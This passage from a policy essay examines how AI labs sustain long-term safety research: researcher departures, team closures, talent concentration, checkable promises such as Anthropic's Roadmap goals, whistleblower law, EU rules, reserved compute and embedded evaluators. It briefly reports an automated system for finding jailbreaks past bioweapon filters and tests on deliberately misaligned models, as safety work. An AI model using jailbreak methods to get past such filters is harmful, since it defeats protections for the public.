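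The same check makes the AlphaFold departures look ordinary. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind in the five years since it came out in 2021, which Nolan calls heavy losses. At DeepMind's usual rate, a group of 29 would lose about 13 people in that time. The Financial Times' lower figure of nearly a quarter covered several AlphaFold papers, and Zeki and the newspaper may also have counted moves to Isomorphic Labs differently.

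Hires per departure is a harder number to interpret, because a lab that is growing fast will score well even if many people leave. If $g$ is a lab's yearly growth and $r$ is its hires per departure, then departures as a share of the staff at the start of the year are

$$e=\frac{g}{r-1}$$

For OpenAI this gives 0.97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21%, and for Anthropic 1.52 ÷ 21, or about 7%. Both results are approximate because the growth figures are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. Still, they suggest that Anthropic keeps its researchers longer, as SignalFire also found, and that growth explains only part of its lead.

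None of these figures shows whether a lab replaced the people it lost with others working on the same question. OpenAI could have hired five or six researchers for every one who left in 2025 and still ended up with fewer people working on long-term alignment.

### Careers and the choice of topic

Researchers have good reason to avoid long projects if teams often close. Suppose a team has a 25% chance of closing each year, and an unfinished project is worth nothing. Someone who plans four one-year projects in a row can expect to finish about two, while someone who plans one four-year project has a 32% chance of finishing it. To be the better choice, the long project has to be worth about six and a half short ones, although it takes only four times as long. The risk at OpenAI has looked higher than 25%, since the Superalignment team lasted about 10 months and the Mission Alignment team about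 16.

Some researchers respond to such odds by leaving instead of choosing shorter projects. Some current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that work on Gemini was displacing the open-ended, long-term science that had attracted them. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 "suddenly" found themselves building products for Google. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, though it said it was still committed to publication. Several senior researchers left and started companies, an option junior researchers rarely have. David Silver, who had worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for a startup called Ineffable Intelligence.

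Zeki's data shows that over the past year DeepMind gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science, while language model specialists made up a larger share of the people who left than of those who joined. This does not fit a simple retreat from science. Offers from rival labs may explain the language model departures better than a change in researchers' interests, since every lab is trying to hire language model experts.

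AI research as a whole shows signs of narrowing. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites studies which found that AI researchers, especially those in industry or working with it, increasingly concentrate on a limited number of tasks and methods. It also cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into industry. But companies could narrow the field without closing any teams, by funding some topics and ignoring others. Isolating the effect of closures would require comparing what researchers studied before and after their team closed with what similar researchers studied in teams that survived. The patent studies come close to this design, but they measure how much people produce and how often others cite it, not the length of the projects they choose.

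Researchers who explain their moves mostly cite influence and trust. The usual argument for joining a lab is that it has the most important models, so safety work there can change them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether AI systems might seek power, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes nearly seven years with time and freedom to think through hard questions about AI, on a team that wanted even readers who distrusted it to be able to check its reasoning. Jobs like that are rare, and Carlsmith gave one up to work on an existing product. Carlsmith wrote the post in a personal capacity but showed it to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

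People who leave AI labs give a range of reasons. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 with "deep reservations" about its advertising plans, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September because he thought AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Chinese commentary *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought research on unemployment would go better outside a company. The commentary argues that they knew about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

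These public accounts are poor evidence of how closures affect what researchers choose to work on. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his resignation over safety did not take anyone away from safety research. A researcher who swaps a five-year question for a six-month one has little reason to write about it publicly. If closures do push people towards quick results, most of the evidence would be in unpublicised decisions like that.

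### Does moving between labs preserve research?

Optimists can point out that when a lab drops a research line, its staff often continue the work somewhere better. The worry is that they increasingly go to the same one or two companies. *Pathways to AGI* supports this concern, at least for safety, and treats Leike's move as part of a pattern in which OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers go to Anthropic.

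Hiring data partly supports this. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Size accounts for some of this, because a larger and older company has more people who might leave. SignalFire says it expected some imbalance with DeepMind. Zeki's more recent figures are less lopsided. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

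*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole AI job market from 2010 to 2022. It draws on about 535 million employment records, identifies AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, and counts moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Among companies that gained workers through these moves, the top tenth took 55.8% of the moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The share for other kinds of work stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less so than other hiring.

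The leading companies also changed more often in AI than in other work. In the United States, 72.6% of the companies at the centre of the AI network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other work. This weakens the idea that talent gets permanently stuck in one place. But the central group is a tenth of all companies, far more than one or two, and includes JPMorgan Chase and Walmart. The data also stops just as ChatGPT appeared. The study is good evidence that AI workers were gathering in fewer companies, but weak evidence about where safety researchers are now.

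Some concentration of researchers may be useful. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026) report in *Ideas and Firm Dynamics* that teams now produce 80% of American patents, up from 45% in 1976, and that inventors have gathered in large companies much faster than other workers have. They argue that this is because teamwork has become more productive and large companies offer more possible teammates. The bankruptcy study is consistent with this, since inventors lost less when their old colleagues moved with them. If ten alignment researchers leave a lab, they will probably get more done together at Anthropic than at ten different companies.

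When a research line sits within one lab, that company's managers decide whether it continues. If a lab has a 25% chance of dropping a line, splitting the work between two such labs cuts the chance that both drop it to about 6%, provided they decide independently. They may not, since Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams announced their turns away from full understanding a year apart, and for some of the same reasons. A line is better protected if some of its researchers work under different pressures, such as at a university or a nonprofit. Former lab employees have founded an independent auditor, AVERI, according to 不懂经, and the Agent Foundations researchers who left MIRI eventually ended up at Resolution. Neither organisation can give its staff the access to unreleased models that they would have at a leading lab.

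## Research promises, credibility and ways to protect long programs

A researcher who joins a four-year safety program relies on the lab's promise to continue it. A funder relies on the same kind of promise when they leave a problem to a lab because the lab says it is working on it. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was little help to either, since nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI was keeping it.

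### What makes a promise checkable

A checkable promise includes a quantity, defined well enough that two people with the same records would agree on whether the lab delivered it. It has a date, because otherwise the lab can always say it will deliver later. It also has a named owner, since a reorganisation can leave nobody responsible for something a whole team promised. The lab publishes its progress, so that people can object to a shortfall while there is still time to correct it. If the lab breaks the promise, it faces a consequence, such as a fine or an embarrassing public admission.

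The promise "We will invest heavily in interpretability" meets none of these conditions. A lab could meet them by promising its head of alignment 2,000 processors for interpretability research every quarter through 2029. It would publish how many the researchers used and pay $10 million to university research for any quarter it fell short.

Even that promise guarantees only effort, and a lab could keep it by running worthless experiments. But nobody can honestly promise a discovery by a certain date, so promises about long-term research mostly have to be about resources and intermediate steps.

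### A goal from Anthropic's Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, comes closer to this standard than OpenAI's pledge did. Anthropic (2026) hopes that stating goals publicly will act as a "forcing function" and get its departments to work together on them. When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

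Some of the archived goals are easy to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks that get past its chemical and biological weapons filters. By January 2027 the method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such jailbreaks. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of filter. The system equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and Anthropic declared the goal complete in October. Readers can see what counted as success, but Anthropic ran the test itself and reported results only for the biological filters.

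The Roadmap's alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", was much vaguer. The Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how its Claude models should behave. The goal's target date was October 1, 2026, and Anthropic reported the outcome on October 19.

| What Anthropic planned in February | What it reported in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date with the one it uses internally | Done, and it plans to continue |
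| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | It ran the check, found nothing its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely |
| Use interpretability when assessing a model's alignment | Interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models |
| Thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned | Done with deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended |

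Anthropic also changed the goal. The February version gave the company 90 days to update the public Constitution after a relevant internal update. In July, Anthropic said the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. It called this a clarification, but the change probably allows more time, because Anthropic has to train the model before deploying it.

In October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal and said it was reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment. That left the Roadmap with no dated alignment goal. On the same page, Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

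The goal had a date and a published outcome, and Anthropic admitted a shortfall. But "thoroughly" doesn't specify an amount, so readers can't tell how large the shortfall was. The public text names no owner for the goal and sets no penalty for missing it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the company's safety policy, describes the Roadmap's goals as non-binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that they are public goals, not commitments.

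Anthropic had a reasonable argument for dropping the check on training data, since the check kept finding nothing new. However, a check that is bad at finding problems would also find nothing new. Planting a few known faults in the sample would help show whether the check can detect problems, but the update does not mention any such test.

The archive leaves out how many people and how much compute Anthropic gave each goal, so readers can't tell whether a goal failed because it was hard or because nobody had time for it. Anthropic also removes sensitive passages from the public Roadmap, but shows the full version to its full-time staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the board.

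A project marked "completed" can also have changed along the way. Anthropic planned one security project to test what its work would be like under extreme precautions, including physical security. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months to free resources for other security work. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, but acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical controls. The archive keeps every version, so readers can find this change by comparing them.

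The largest gap is research that never became a public goal. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave up full decomposition as its main aim. The Roadmap has no entry for this change because full decomposition was never on it.

### What former OpenAI staff could say

Former employees can fill some of these gaps if they are free to talk, but until May 2024 many people who had left OpenAI were not. Willison (2024) quotes the Vox report that revealed the company's exit agreement, which banned former staff from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

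Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Most people would find that a hard choice, so the silence of someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied with its safety work.

Sam Altman denied knowing that the agreement threatened people's equity, but Gizmodo relayed a report that he and two other executives had signed some of the documents containing that threat. Signing them wouldn't prove that he read them closely, but it would make ignorance a weaker excuse. In any case, the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

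On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the ban on criticising the company from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from that ban. According to Quartz, it did not release those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. Such mutual agreements are most likely in negotiated departures, which probably include those of senior people who know most about how the company makes decisions.

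### Whistleblower protection in 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter pointing out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

California partly addressed this in September 2025 with *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), or SB 53. The act bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can also report violations of the act. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed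 the employee anyway. That rule could matter in disputes where outsiders can't tell who is right, such as the one over OpenAI's 2026 firings. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats those firings as a warning about self-policing.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees can rely only on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or the public.

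Someone who reported that a lab had given a research team too little compute would struggle to qualify for protection under SB 53. An interpretability researcher may not be responsible for managing incidents, and even one who is would find it hard to show that a smaller budget for work on future systems creates a specific danger now. The law would not protect a public post like Jan Leike's.

Federal law had no equivalent protection for AI employees when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They doubted that existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover warnings of "substantial and specific" dangers even when the company had broken no law. The bill went to a Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator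 Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements still discourage people from going to the government.

### The law regulates procedures more than research

SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but it does not require any lab to do safety research. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that California chose to trust companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted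 similar legal frameworks.

A lab could close its whole interpretability team without breaking SB 53, unless its framework relied on the team's work. In that case, it could change the framework and explain why. If it ignored the framework instead, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. These rules also give companies a reason to keep research promises out of their frameworks, where breaking them could become illegal.

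The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further on resources. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage serious risks enough staff, money, information and compute. They must also give model evaluation teams enough time, and the code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

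A company can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. OpenAI put research and safety under the same vice-president in July 2026, so it would need to give the monitoring job to someone else to use this option.

The code's protections cover work to assess and control a company's models. A recital addresses research into better methods, but it says only that the chapter "should encourage" companies to advance the state of the art. The code often calls for companies to use the best available methods, so a lab may have to adopt a safety technique that somebody else discovers. But the lab has no clear duty to look for one, and it could disband a team like Superalignment and still comply.

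### Reserved compute

The law leaves long-term research mostly to the labs, so the obvious way to protect it is to reserve compute that managers can't lend to a product team in a busy quarter. OpenAI's 20% pledge was a loosely worded attempt at this. The EU code has a narrower requirement, adequate compute for evaluations, but a regulator can at least ask about it.

SB 53 also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research in the public interest. A lab's managers couldn't take that compute away. However, this part of the act takes effect only if California funds it.

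Reserving compute can also protect a bad idea. If Google DeepMind had reserved compute for sparse autoencoders alone, its researchers would have had a reason to continue with them after the disappointing test. A lab would do better to reserve compute for safety research as a whole and let the researchers move it between methods. The lab could then drop a failed method without cutting its safety budget. Somebody would still have to judge whether the whole group was achieving anything, but less often than every quarter.

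### Multi-year budgets

A multi-year budget protects both salaries and compute, and it sets in advance when managers may reconsider the funding. It can save or waste money, depending on how well those managers recognise failure.

Suppose a lab has ten research lines that each cost one unit a year, and two of them would succeed after four years. At every review, managers stop half of the remaining failing lines, but they also stop some good ones by mistake. The table gives the average cost per success for this invented example.

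| When managers review the lines | If each review stops 10% of good lines | If each review stops 30% of good lines |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 15 | 29 |
| Once, after two years | 18 | 22 |
| Not until the end | 20 | 20 |

If managers rarely mistake a good line for a bad one, they should review every year, and protecting lines from review would only keep failures going. If they often make that mistake, funding all ten lines to the end is cheaper, even though eight will fail. Long-horizon research is probably closer to the second case, because slow progress and failure look so similar in the early years. But nobody has measured how often labs make this mistake, and a single review halfway through is a sensible compromise for labs that don't know their error rate.

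Some companies are willing to plan five years ahead, at least for evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI independently. But an expectation is weaker than a commitment, and the money is for checking models rather than for long-term alignment research.

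### Outside funders

Outside funding can protect long research programs because a lab can't cut a budget it doesn't control. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project uses public money to support alignment researchers outside the institute, so a product race at one company doesn't have to end their work. Private funders can do the same, as Coefficient Giving did when its grant to Resolution helped bring Agent Foundations back.

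Outside funding can't fully replace a lab's own research, because the researchers it supports usually lack access to the newest models. Funders also change their priorities, as a government may after an election. A research line is safer with two or three funders whose grants end in different years than with a single large grant.

Funders can also keep paying for work that has failed, especially if they can't see the results. MIRI ended its private research voluntarily while it still had funding, but less candid leaders could have gone on spending. Paying grants in stages would reduce this danger if researchers had to show someone their results, in confidence if necessary, before each payment.

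### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Such evaluators could protect research indirectly by checking whether a lab keeps its promises. For example, they could read the full version of Anthropic's Roadmap or count the people still working on a goal.

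*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's account of the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

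That rule would seriously limit any investigation of neglected research. Much of the evidence that Superalignment lacked compute came from employees' accounts, and an evaluator might need the company's approval to publish similar ones. A four-month visit is also too short to follow a four-year program. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

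Evaluators' independence is also a problem. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should not be owned by AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture helps companies adopt AI, so readers of its evaluations would need to know how much of that business involves Anthropic's models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

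Evaluators could also make labs too reluctant to end projects. If they criticise every abandoned promise, managers may keep a hopeless project running to get a good report. Evaluators would do better to ask whether the lab had a good reason to stop and whether it said so promptly.

### A duty to publish when a line ends

Another option is to let labs drop any research line as long as they publish what they stopped, the evidence behind the decision, where the staff and duties went, and which data or code others can use. Google DeepMind's researchers did much of this voluntarily when they turned away from sparse autoencoders.

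Anthropic has accepted a limited version of this duty for some policy goals. It promised that within six weeks of a report on data retention, it would either set a new goal or announce that it would not. On May 5, 2026, six days before the deadline, it announced that it would not set one and gave its reasons. It has also promised to publish, in January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why there isn't one.

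A general rule would need a threshold, since a large lab runs hundreds of projects and nobody would read an explanation for each one it dropped. The rule could cover any line that a company has mentioned in a public promise, and any safety team that has existed for more than a year. Companies would object that an explanation could reveal their plans to competitors. SB 53 already addresses this concern for the documents it requires by letting companies remove trade secrets and security details. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

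A duty to announce when a research line ends is less likely than a guaranteed budget to prolong failing research, because the lab can still stop whenever it likes. The main risk is that a lab will leave one person on an abandoned project to avoid announcing its end. An annual count of the staff and compute assigned to each line would make this easy to spot.
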